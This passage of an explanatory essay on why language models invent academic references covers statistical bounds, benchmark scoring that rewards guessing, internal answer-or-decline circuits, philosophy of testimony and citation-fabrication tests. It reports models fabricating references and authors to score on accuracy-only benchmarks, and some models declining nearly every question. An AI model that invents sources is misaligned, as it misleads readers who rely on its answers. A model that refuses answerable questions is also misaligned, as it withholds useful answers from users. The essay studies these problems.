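Here sr is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question in the data, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. If 20% of birthdays appear once among 100 million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, before subtracting δ. With one million examples, the bound drops to about 0.08, so the simple rule that 20% of facts seen once means 20% errors holds only with a great deal of data.

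Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. This is about half the rise that the simple rule predicts, but it is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

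They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples when fine-tuning language models on short biographies cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight setups they tried. Repetition works by making a model overconfident about facts it has learned well, which leaves less probability for invented ones. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data.

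### Rarely cited papers

Kalai and Vempala thought that this result did not explain why models invent academic references. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on the author's CV, a university web page and several indexes. Only very recent papers are likely to appear once or not at all. Kalai and Vempala concluded that inventing titles is not statistically necessary, and suggested that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

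Tests of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, support this explanation. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its details appear in training data. The model's references to computer science papers were more accurate for papers with more citations, and beyond about 1,000 citations it reproduced the details almost word for word. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a field with fewer papers. When asked for recent papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 invented one, apparently from parts of several real papers.

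A rarely cited paper therefore differs from an unlisted birthday because its details probably appear in the training text several times, though not often enough for the model to retain them. The evidence has limits, because citation counts are only a rough guide to what the training text contains, and the computer science test used an output format that did not allow the answer "I don't know."

If there is no statistical minimum for the error rate on references, developers should be able to reduce it greatly. The rate does vary widely, from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models given the same prompts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). Kalai and Vempala suggested having the model consult a database when it answers, even one built entirely from its training data.

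### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think developers do too little of this because of how models are scored on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while declining earns none.

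The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If the examiner wants answers only when the model's confidence is above t, an error should cost t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, this is 3 points, so the same guess earns

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4

on average, and the model does better to decline. The table shows how four thresholds treat a weak guess and a fairly strong one.

| Answer only above | Cost of an error | Average score at 40% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
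|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Examiners have long used such penalties for people, for example in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the benchmarks that developers already care about. They doubt that another specialized hallucination test would help, because a model that does well on it would still lose points on the other benchmarks. Stating the penalty also avoids an argument over its size, since a good model can adjust to any value.

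*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, getting 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is therefore better by accuracy alone, but when both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

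They then tried a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. With no mention of scoring, this lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it:

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Score at penalty 1 without the check | Score at penalty 1 with the check |
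|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the check improved the scores at every penalty level tested, including zero. The result for zero is less impressive because they used a different method there. The instructions told the models never to decline, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead. Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. They were too confident in their answers, and stating the penalty did not fully correct this.

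The experiment shows that ordinary marking makes a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from marking. OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini to decline to answer often, even though most benchmarks still gave no credit for it, so developers can resist the incentive.

### Whether benchmarks have changed

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4 points, and a passable answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. The 2026 version of the paper repeats this review and reports no change in how any of the ten are marked.

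Some developers and testers have added other measures alongside accuracy, which does not show how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. For its AA-Omniscience benchmark, the testing firm Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on that benchmark in April 2026, but its hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten.

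### Signals inside models

If a model's false statements are guesses, there should be some sign of uncertainty inside it when it makes them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a relevant mechanism. The model studied tends to decline to answer by default, but internal features that respond to known names, such as those of famous people, can override this and let it answer.

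This mechanism would fail if a name were familiar but the requested fact were not. A request for a paper by a well-known scientist might switch off the default even though the model has no reliable record of the scientist's papers, and the model would then fill in a plausible title. Other researchers have linked hallucinations to such misfires.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers a question. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that didn't contain the answer.

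From the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens, Nguyen and colleagues took the highest among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an admission such as "I don't know":

Δ(x) = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token.

If Δ(x) is zero or more, the model leans toward answering question x. The sign of Δ(x) matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

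The models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma. Δ(x) still helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher Δ(x) about 81% of the time. The models often leaned less toward answering when they should have declined, but not always by enough to favor declining.

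To find out where this happens, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each component of the model. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing all of them open in one run and shut in another. Most gates moved with the push. The components whose gates resisted it, typically about 5% of the total, make up what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favor declining act mostly in roughly the last fifth of the model. In one example from a small Qwen model, the late signal reduced the lean toward answering but left Δ(x) at +3.25, so the model answered.

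The late signal is also weak. Making the answering components ten times stronger almost stopped models from declining questions they should have answered, but models still answered many unanswerable questions even with the declining components 1,000 times stronger. However, this account is complicated by the finding that removing the answering components made models answer more often, apparently because these components also help to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

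Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, and a further test supports this view. They trained a small program to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. The program was right 81% of the time and wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, versus 69% and 32% for the sign of Δ(x). So the models contained useful information about when to decline, but it did not reach their output.

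Nguyen and colleagues point out that the study does not cover wrong answers to questions that have a right answer. A request for papers on an obscure topic usually has a right answer, so most invented references are outside the study's scope.

### Asking about the same reference again

A user can ask a model more questions about a reference without being able to inspect the model's components. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. If a model has learned about a real paper, it should name the same authors each time. If it has invented the paper, it will probably have to invent the authors too, and may give different names each time.

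The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Meta's Llama 2, for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as real if an exact search on Bing found it. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. The researchers then asked each model in three separate sessions who wrote each of its titles, and had the same model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped.

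One invented title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey." The model answered yes both times it was asked whether this paper existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles and two others in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Agrawal and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent author lists like these for invented references, but often gave the correct authors for real ones. They concluded that changing how models generate answers might reduce invented references, possibly without any change to training.

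Asking a model directly whether a reference is real is much less reliable. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test in which twelve models judged 100 hand-checked citations, half of them valid. Random guessing would get about 50 right. Eleven models got between 32 and 48 right, and the twelfth, ERNIE, got 56 only by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid citations.

Comparing authors can expose a fabricated reference, but a corrupted one may pass if the model has learned the wrong details and repeats them every time. A model could easily learn a misprint that dozens of authors have copied. The method also can't detect an unsupported citation, because a real paper has the same authors whatever someone cites it for.

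### Objections to the guessing view

The mathematical bound applies to models straight out of pretraining, but chatbots are trained further before people use them. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and point out that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know," would never hallucinate. Such a program would be badly calibrated in their sense, and any model can become so after further training. The bound therefore explains where errors come from, but the argument about why they persist rests on the weaker evidence about marking.

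Other researchers argue that any model will inevitably hallucinate. To prove this, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. They add that some problems have no general solution, such as predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop, and that a model of finite size can't store unlimited facts.

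These arguments show that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also believe. But the proof counts any failure to give the true answer as a hallucination, including declining to answer, so it does not show that a model has to state falsehoods. Mohsin and colleagues reply that refusing to answer leaves the model incomplete. This is true, but a reader checking references would much rather have an incomplete list than an invented entry.

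The bound also gives no error rate for a model that searches the web. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers such models and that the marking problem remains, because marking still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing convincing. They do not measure this effect. Penalizing guesses also might not make a model use its search results, and the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test often seemed not to use theirs.

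The evidence from inside models comes mostly from small ones. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and their program again made better decisions than Δ(x) alone, by about 6 percentage points. The leading commercial models are more capable, and outsiders can't examine their components this way. The experiment with stated penalties tested four leading models, which also answered too often, but it can't show whether a late, weak signal was the reason.

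A more practical objection is that a model that declines to answer also withholds useful answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *I-CALM*, using questions about little-known facts. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the researchers told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. They then made it guess at the questions it had declined, which showed that it had withheld more than half of the correct answers it could have given. A small Llama model with the same instruction declined almost every question.

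More detailed instructions reduced the loss. Zong and colleagues asked for a confidence estimate, added principles about truthfulness, and told the model it would receive 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its correct answers, but 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, so a model with accurate confidence estimates would have got less than 30% of its answers wrong.

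## The view that trust belongs to whoever answers for the text

A reader who knows a model's error rate still has nobody to hold responsible when one of its answers misleads him. Supporters of the accountability view think this affects what he should believe as well as whom he can blame. They can draw on a theory philosophers developed for human speakers.

### Taking someone's word

In 1946 the philosopher J. L. Austin compared telling people things with making promises. A listener may rely on what a speaker claims to know and repeat it on her authority, and if she spoke carelessly, she may be responsible for the trouble this causes him. Hinchman (2005) defended this idea in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* by distinguishing two ways of giving someone a reason to believe something. A speaker can influence the listener's evidence, which leaves him responsible for his conclusion, or she can invite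 him to trust her and so take on part of that responsibility.

In Hinchman's example, A looks as if he needs to know the time, so S tells him that it is noon. If A thinks this gives him no reason at all to believe it, he slights her. He would not slight her by doubting only her watch, perhaps because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Nor would he necessarily slight her if he had merely overheard her telling someone else. Hinchman's explanation is that S invited A to trust her and A refused. His definition of telling, slightly simplified, is:

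A speaker tells a listener something if and only if the speaker asserts it intending the listener to gain a prima facie right to believe it by recognizing this very intention, and the listener does recognize it.

A prima facie right is one that further information can defeat, such as the news that S's watch runs fast. The invitation also gives S an obligation. If someone challenges A's belief, A can ask S for a reason to hold it, and if she has none, she is at fault for misleading him. Hinchman includes a journal's readers among the people a speaker may be telling, so his account also covers published text.

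Richard Moran developed a similar theory, which philosophers call the assurance theory, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and a later book. According to Moran, a speaker who tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and this makes her statement a reason to believe it. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes his contrast between telling someone something and uttering words because of electrical stimulation of the brain. A listener might learn something from such words, but the person uttering them need not have understood them or meant to give anyone a reason to believe something. Someone who blurts out a remark and regrets it, however, has still said it and has to answer for it.

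A thermometer reading is like the words produced by stimulation. It is evidence of the temperature whatever anyone intends, but nobody has given their word that it is correct. A person who relies on it needs some reason to think the thermometer is accurate.

### Text that nobody has checked

On the assurance theory, a chatbot's answer is like the thermometer reading unless the chatbot can take responsibility for it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most critics think responsibility for what machines do must always rest with a human being. If they are right, a chatbot's statement that it has checked its references gives the reader no assurance, even though it is worded as an assurance. The reader may still have good reason to believe the answer, but that reason has to come from evidence that such answers are usually right.

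The case is different when a person signs a text without checking it. The signer does tell her readers what is in it, because she intends them to rely on her and they recognize this. They can demand reasons from her, and she can't excuse herself by saying that a model wrote it. Courts treat lawyers who file invented references this way. In Hinchman's terms, the signer has abused her position by inviting trust that she could not live up to.

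Some authors now state what they are answering for. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) names the Claude and OpenAI models that helped draft and edit the paper, and accepts responsibility for all its theoretical claims and errors. Readers therefore know who is responsible for a mistake, but not which sentences a model drafted or how carefully Reynolds checked them.

The ratio that Goldman used for agreeing experts gives a way to estimate what a signature is worth as evidence:

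P(the author signs the claim, given that it is true) / P(the author signs the claim, given that it is false).

Suppose that 90% of the claims in a model's draft are true. If the author signs everything the model produces, the ratio is 1 and her signature adds nothing. If she checks the draft and removes half of the false claims but none of the true ones, the ratio is 2. The odds that a remaining claim is true then rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, or from 90% to about 95%. (These figures are invented.)

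An assurance theorist would object that this calculation treats the signature as evidence and leaves out the guarantee it gives. But a guarantee reduces the number of false claims in a text only if it leads someone to check them.

### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

The rival theory bases trust on reliability rather than assurance. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey supports it with an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Stella, a creationist, teaches fourth grade. She does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks and teaches her class that it did. The children believe her. Lackey argues that they come to know this although Stella does not, since she doesn't believe it. On Lackey's account, they can learn it from her because her statement is reliable, whatever she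 believes.

A language model could be a source of knowledge in the same way. Suppose that a model's statements about drug doses are almost always right because of how its developers trained it. Its lack of beliefs would then matter no more than Stella's creationism. Even if the model understands nothing, as supporters of the imitation view claim, a reader could still learn the correct dose from it.

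Lackey also objects to the assurance theory. If a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn eavesdrops, your friend has given an assurance to you but not to her. Yet if you and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say, it is hard to see why your belief should be any better justified than hers. Hinchman later accepted, in *Assurance and Warrant* (2014), that earlier versions of the theory had not adequately explained why it matters whom the speaker addresses.

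Unlike Evelyn, you have a right to complain if the shop is closed. This suggests that assurance gives a listener someone to hold responsible but does not by itself make the statement more likely to be true.

The reliability theory also explains why a lucky guess is not enough for knowledge. In an example by Sanford Goldberg, Wilma knows that Fred is a reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred has made something up for the first time in his life, but it happens to be true. Wilma has a true belief and was right to trust Fred, yet she does not seem to know where Barney was. A reader is in much the same position if a model guesses at a reference and happens to produce a real one.

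Stella doesn't believe what she teaches, but she does tell it to her students, and parents or the school could hold her to account if it were wrong. Her case counts against the idea that a speaker must know what she passes on, but not against the accountability view's claim that someone must answer for it. To count against both, an example would need a source with neither beliefs nor responsibilities.

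### Passing on knowledge that a source lacks

Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, provides one. Many philosophers think that testimony can pass knowledge on but not create it. Baggio states their principle as follows, for a receiver R and a sender S:

if R believes p solely on the basis of S's testimony, and R knows p, then S knows p.

He calls this a counter-closure principle because it traces knowledge back to its source, whereas closure principles trace it forward to its consequences. If the principle is true, nobody can come to know something solely from the testimony of a system that knows nothing.

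Baggio compares Stella with two other sources. Lilith, a science teacher invented by the philosopher Federica Malfatti, denies climate change in private but teaches her students the scientific consensus because she considers this her duty. HealthBot-X, an imaginary medical AI with no beliefs, correctly suggests a rare neurological disorder to doctors who have failed for years to explain a patient's symptoms. Baggio argues that the three cases have the same structure, so anyone who thinks that Stella's students gain knowledge should accept that the doctors do too.

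One reply is that these sources are mere conduits for knowledge that really comes from the textbooks or the medical tests. Baggio borrows two answers from Lackey. First, a creationist could have written the textbook, and students could still learn from it. Second, if Stella had believed in evolution, people would have given her credit for teaching it, so dismissing her role because she doesn't believe in it assumes the point in dispute. The second answer is weaker for machines, since people who think HealthBot-X is a conduit would probably say the same of a machine that had beliefs.

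The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a looser version of the principle, held by other philosophers, in which only the first speaker in a chain has to know. The biologists behind Stella's textbooks presumably did. A chatbot that finds a web page and reports it accurately could also pass this test. The test is much harder to apply to an answer a model produces from its training, because the answer may draw on thousands of texts and have no identifiable first speaker.

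There may also be no first speaker to find. Baggio mentions AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted protein structures biologists had long failed to work out. But the doctors in Baggio's story could check HealthBot-X's suggestion with an antibody test, so the story is better evidence that a machine can lead people to knowledge than that its output alone is enough.

Baggio discusses a similar principle about reasoning, with two examples that fit the kinds of source error well. A man whose watch reads 2:58 concludes that he is not late for a 7:00 meeting. The time is actually 2:57, but he still knows that he is not late, because "about 2:58" is true and supports the same conclusion. In the other example, someone sees a classmate, Nogot, driving a Ford that he says is his, and concludes that a member of the class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but the conclusion is true because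 another classmate, Havit, does. Nothing close to the false premise supports the conclusion, so the person doesn't know it. A reference with the wrong year is like the watch, because the reader can still find the work and the support it gives. A fabricated reference is like Nogot's Ford, because the claim attached to it may be true, but the reference gives no reason to think so.

### Whether a machine can testify

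Philosophers have usually held that only people can testify. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) discuss a compromise called quasi-testimony, which holds that devices can testify under some conditions despite differing from people in several ways. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn from both in the same way.

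Two of the differences they listed are now out of date. They wrote that machines do not make assertions playfully or imaginatively, and that computers can't easily switch to contexts nobody programmed them for. Chatbots now write fiction and move from tax to poetry in one conversation. The loudspeaker is an easy case, because an airport normally decides what its announcements will say and can answer for them, but nobody approves a chatbot's sentences before the user reads them.

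Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't make assertions. When people share knowledge by asserting something, they cooperate, and this requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to consider what the other person wants from the conversation and act accordingly. Someone who receives this respect in a joint project ought to return it rather than mooch. Almotahari holds that we don't owe this respect to present-day models, and concludes that they don't have it for us and so can't cooperate or assert.

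The argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe models to what models are like. Someone could accept that a model is disposed to serve a user's goals but deny that the user owes it the same in return, because a user can't wrong a model by ignoring its interests if it has none. Almotahari would say that such a disposition is not respect. Even if that is right, readers can still learn from models. Almotahari suggests that models may convey knowledge as reliable clocks do, which would make them indicators rather than informants.

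Others think the compromise is unnecessary, for opposite reasons. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and sees no need for a separate category. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that present systems lack the intentions that testimony requires, but would keep the concept of testimony as it is and treat these systems as if they were testifiers when this helps to answer a question. For example, a user choosing between two AI systems that disagree faces much the same problem as Goldman's novice with two experts. Bell's approach is more useful to a reader than a new definition, provided the reader remembers where the comparison fails. It fails when the novice judges an expert by who employs her and what she stands to lose by being wrong, because a model has no career to protect.

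### An accountable author who is often wrong

An author might sign everything she publishes and promptly correct her mistakes, yet make claims that are wrong 30% of the time. On the assurance theory, her readers have a prima facie right to take her word until they learn her record. On Lackey's theory, they would not be justified even before then, because the speaker must in fact be reliable.

Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, addresses the general problem behind such cases. Speakers lie and say things they lack the authority to back up, so it is unclear why their assurance should give anyone a reason to believe them. Faulkner argues that the reason comes from trusting the speaker, and that the same logic applies to beliefs based on evidence. If so, assurance has a weaker claim to be a special kind of reason.

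A reader who needs a single fact would do better with a model that is right 95% of the time on that kind of question than with this author, because her corrections may reach him only after he has acted on the mistake. They are more useful to a reader who can wait and to anyone who reads the text later.

### An unaccountable system that is usually right

The two theories give almost the same advice about a model that is usually right but that nobody answers for. An assurance theorist would let a reader use it like a thermometer, if he has evidence that it is accurate. Lackey would ask for something similar, because she thinks that a source must be reliable and that the listener must also have some positive reason to rely on it. In one of her examples, someone finds a notebook that aliens have dropped. It contains a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the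 aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, but believing it would be irrational because he has no idea whether the notebook is reliable.

Some reliability theorists do not require the listener to have such a reason, and their theory gives him little guidance. Suppose Rebecca tells you that one highway is jammed and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no way to tell. On some versions of the theory, you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Even if that is right, you can't act on it. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar chatbots has the same problem.

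In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) try to give people a way to check whether AI systems are reliable. They work at Google, which develops such systems. They hold that a system can give justified answers without understanding or intentions if it reliably tracks the truth. Their demanding proposal would base trust on demonstrated competence, on whether others can test and refute what the system produces, and on honest habits of inquiry. They also call for technical records of where information came from. They worry that critical review by people could become obsolete as AI systems take over more of the work of producing knowledge.

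A reader also has to ask what a system is reliable at. For example, a single error rate for GPT-4.1's references would not show how the rate differs between famous and obscure papers.

Without an accountable author, there may be nobody to correct a mistake. Reynolds uses "answerable" in a broader sense, in which a statement is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can change what gets produced, accepted or withdrawn. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and standards that would expose an error. It is only weakly answerable if a model writes it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. An invented citation is weakly answerable for the same reason.

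In this sense a text can be answerable without an author who takes the blame. A program that looks up every reference and deletes those it can't find would do more to correct an article than an author who signs it without reading it. But the program would still miss real references that don't support the claims they are cited for.

### A company that stands behind its model

A company might offer to answer for what its model writes. Philosophers have considered whether groups can testify to things that none of their members know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of their examples, a 2002 report by the UN Population Commission. Different members worked out the population trends in North, Central and South America, and none of them knew all three until the report appeared, yet the commission seems to have testified to all three. By this reasoning, a company could testify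 to something that no employee knows.

The comparison is limited because members of the commission had evidence for each part of the report and the commission chose to issue it, whereas a company does not choose each answer its chatbot gives. The company could guarantee that 95% of answers on some subject are correct, as a manufacturer guarantees a thermometer's accuracy, or it could promise, much as an insurer does, to compensate anyone harmed by a wrong answer. Neither would count as telling the user something in Hinchman's sense, because the company has no intention about the particular claim the user reads.

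Insurance can still be evidence that a model is reliable, because a company that would lose a lot of money over wrong answers has a motive to test its model and make it decline questions it often gets wrong. On the reliability theory, the guarantee matters only as evidence about the error rate, so a reader would do better to look at the error rate itself if the company publishes it. An assurance theorist would add that the reader should check the terms, because a company that tells users to verify every answer has not given its word for any of them.

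## How often models get sources wrong in tests

If hallucinations are guesses that developers can reduce, newer models should get fewer sources wrong than older ones. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find all 636 works the reviews cited. They found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

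Later tests found some improvements as large as this one, but one newer model did worse than its predecessor. The tests also show that a model can name a real paper but get its authors wrong, or cite it for something it does not say.

### References written from memory

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full, with an identifier. The models had no web search, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

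This produced 24,518 responses. A conventional program searched four bibliographic indexes for each title, and the researchers checked the close matches by hand. They sorted the responses into four groups:

- *Verifiable (30.9%):* the title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper.
- *Partial match (12.0%):* the title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
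- *Fabricated (55.4%):* the title matches no paper in the indexes.
- *Declined (1.7%):* the model did not supply a reference.

A verifiable reference could still have the wrong authors, journal or year. Only 14.9% of all responses were right in every detail.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. The share of fabricated references ran from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model that never produced a verifiable reference. Among models from the same developer, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references. For example, 2.2% of references from Meta's Llama 4 Scout were verifiable, compared with 36.5% from the larger Llama 4 Maverick. This fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent titles because they lack the capacity to store so many, although developers may also train models of different sizes differently.

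The five models first released in 2026 did better than the group as a whole, fabricating 35.3% of their responses and getting every detail right in 31.8%. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may do better partly because their training data extends to a later date, so the improvement may not come from better judgment about when to guess.

The task may also have been harder than citing a source for an ordinary claim. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that Topaz's team had found in print, so there may be no real paper that fits the passage well. The models hardly ever reproduced the published fabrications and usually made up different ones, which suggests that they were guessing rather than repeating false references from their training text.

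### Real papers with invented co-authors

When a model did name a real paper and give a working identifier, it usually also got the journal (97.1%) and the year (95.8%) right. It got the author list right only 51.7% of the time. Typically, when it got the list wrong, it gave the correct first author and invented the rest.

Topaz and colleagues accepted shortened author lists. For a paper by Adams, Brown and Chen (invented names), "Adams et al." and "Adams and Brown" would both pass, but "Adams and Davis" would fail. A likely reason for this pattern is that other papers often mention a work by its first author alone, so that name appears far more often in a model's training data than the others.

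Models that found real papers equally well could differ greatly on authors, as the table shows.

| Model | Verifiable references | Authors right, among verifiable references | Every detail right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

No model did better than Claude Opus 4.6, at 54.6%. These three models would have scored about the same on a test that checked only whether the cited papers exist.

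A model can also give a real title with the wrong identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but the identifier led to an orthodontics paper. Another gave a real immunotherapy title with the identifier of an economics paper. References like these count as partial matches. Their other details were also less reliable, with the journal correct in 67.7% of cases and the year in 65.0%.

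*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) seems to show the opposite pattern. In GPT-4o's literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions, 36.2% of the references to real journal articles had a wrong DOI, but only 14.9% had a wrong author list. The results for identifiers are closer than they look, because Topaz and colleagues put references with no working identifier in a separate group, which makes up 28% of all the real titles in their test.

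The results for authors conflict, and the choice of model can't explain it, because Topaz and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found its author lists right in only 29.8% of verifiable references. The task may explain some of the difference. A model that writes its own review can cite papers whose details it can reproduce accurately, but fewer papers fit when it has to fill a gap in someone else's text.

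### What happens when a model declines

Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and the other 24 models less than 3%. Opus 4.8 therefore comes closest to the behavior that Kalai and colleagues recommend, and it had the lowest fabrication rate. But it answered only 47.9% of the prompts, so the share of its actual references that it fabricated was

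10.2 / 47.9 = 21.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined, fabricated 13.0%. A reference from Opus 4.8 was more likely to be fabricated than one from Sonnet 4.5.

The scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose gives another way to compare the two models. Suppose a real paper earns 1 point, a fabricated one loses 3 and declining earns nothing. Over 100 prompts, Opus 4.8 would name about 38 real papers and fabricate about 10, for a score of roughly 7. Sonnet 4.5 would name at least 84 and fabricate 13, for a score of at least 45. This counts a real paper with invented co-authors as a success, which favors Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is also rough because the models did not all receive the same passages equally often.

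Being able to decline may still have helped Opus 4.8 fabricate far fewer references, if it declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented one. To find out, researchers would have to make it guess at the references it withheld, as Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini's withheld answers to factual questions.

### Why the rates vary so much between tests

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o mini fabricated 7.9% of its references in a test based on a guideline for treating hip fractures. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the ten-model audit from March 2026, found a hallucination rate of 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The two tests asked for different things and counted errors differently, and both differences matter a great deal.

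The audit covers 69,557 references that the models produced without retrieval. Its author, M. Z. Naser, gave each one a score from 0 to 100 by comparing it with records in three databases:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

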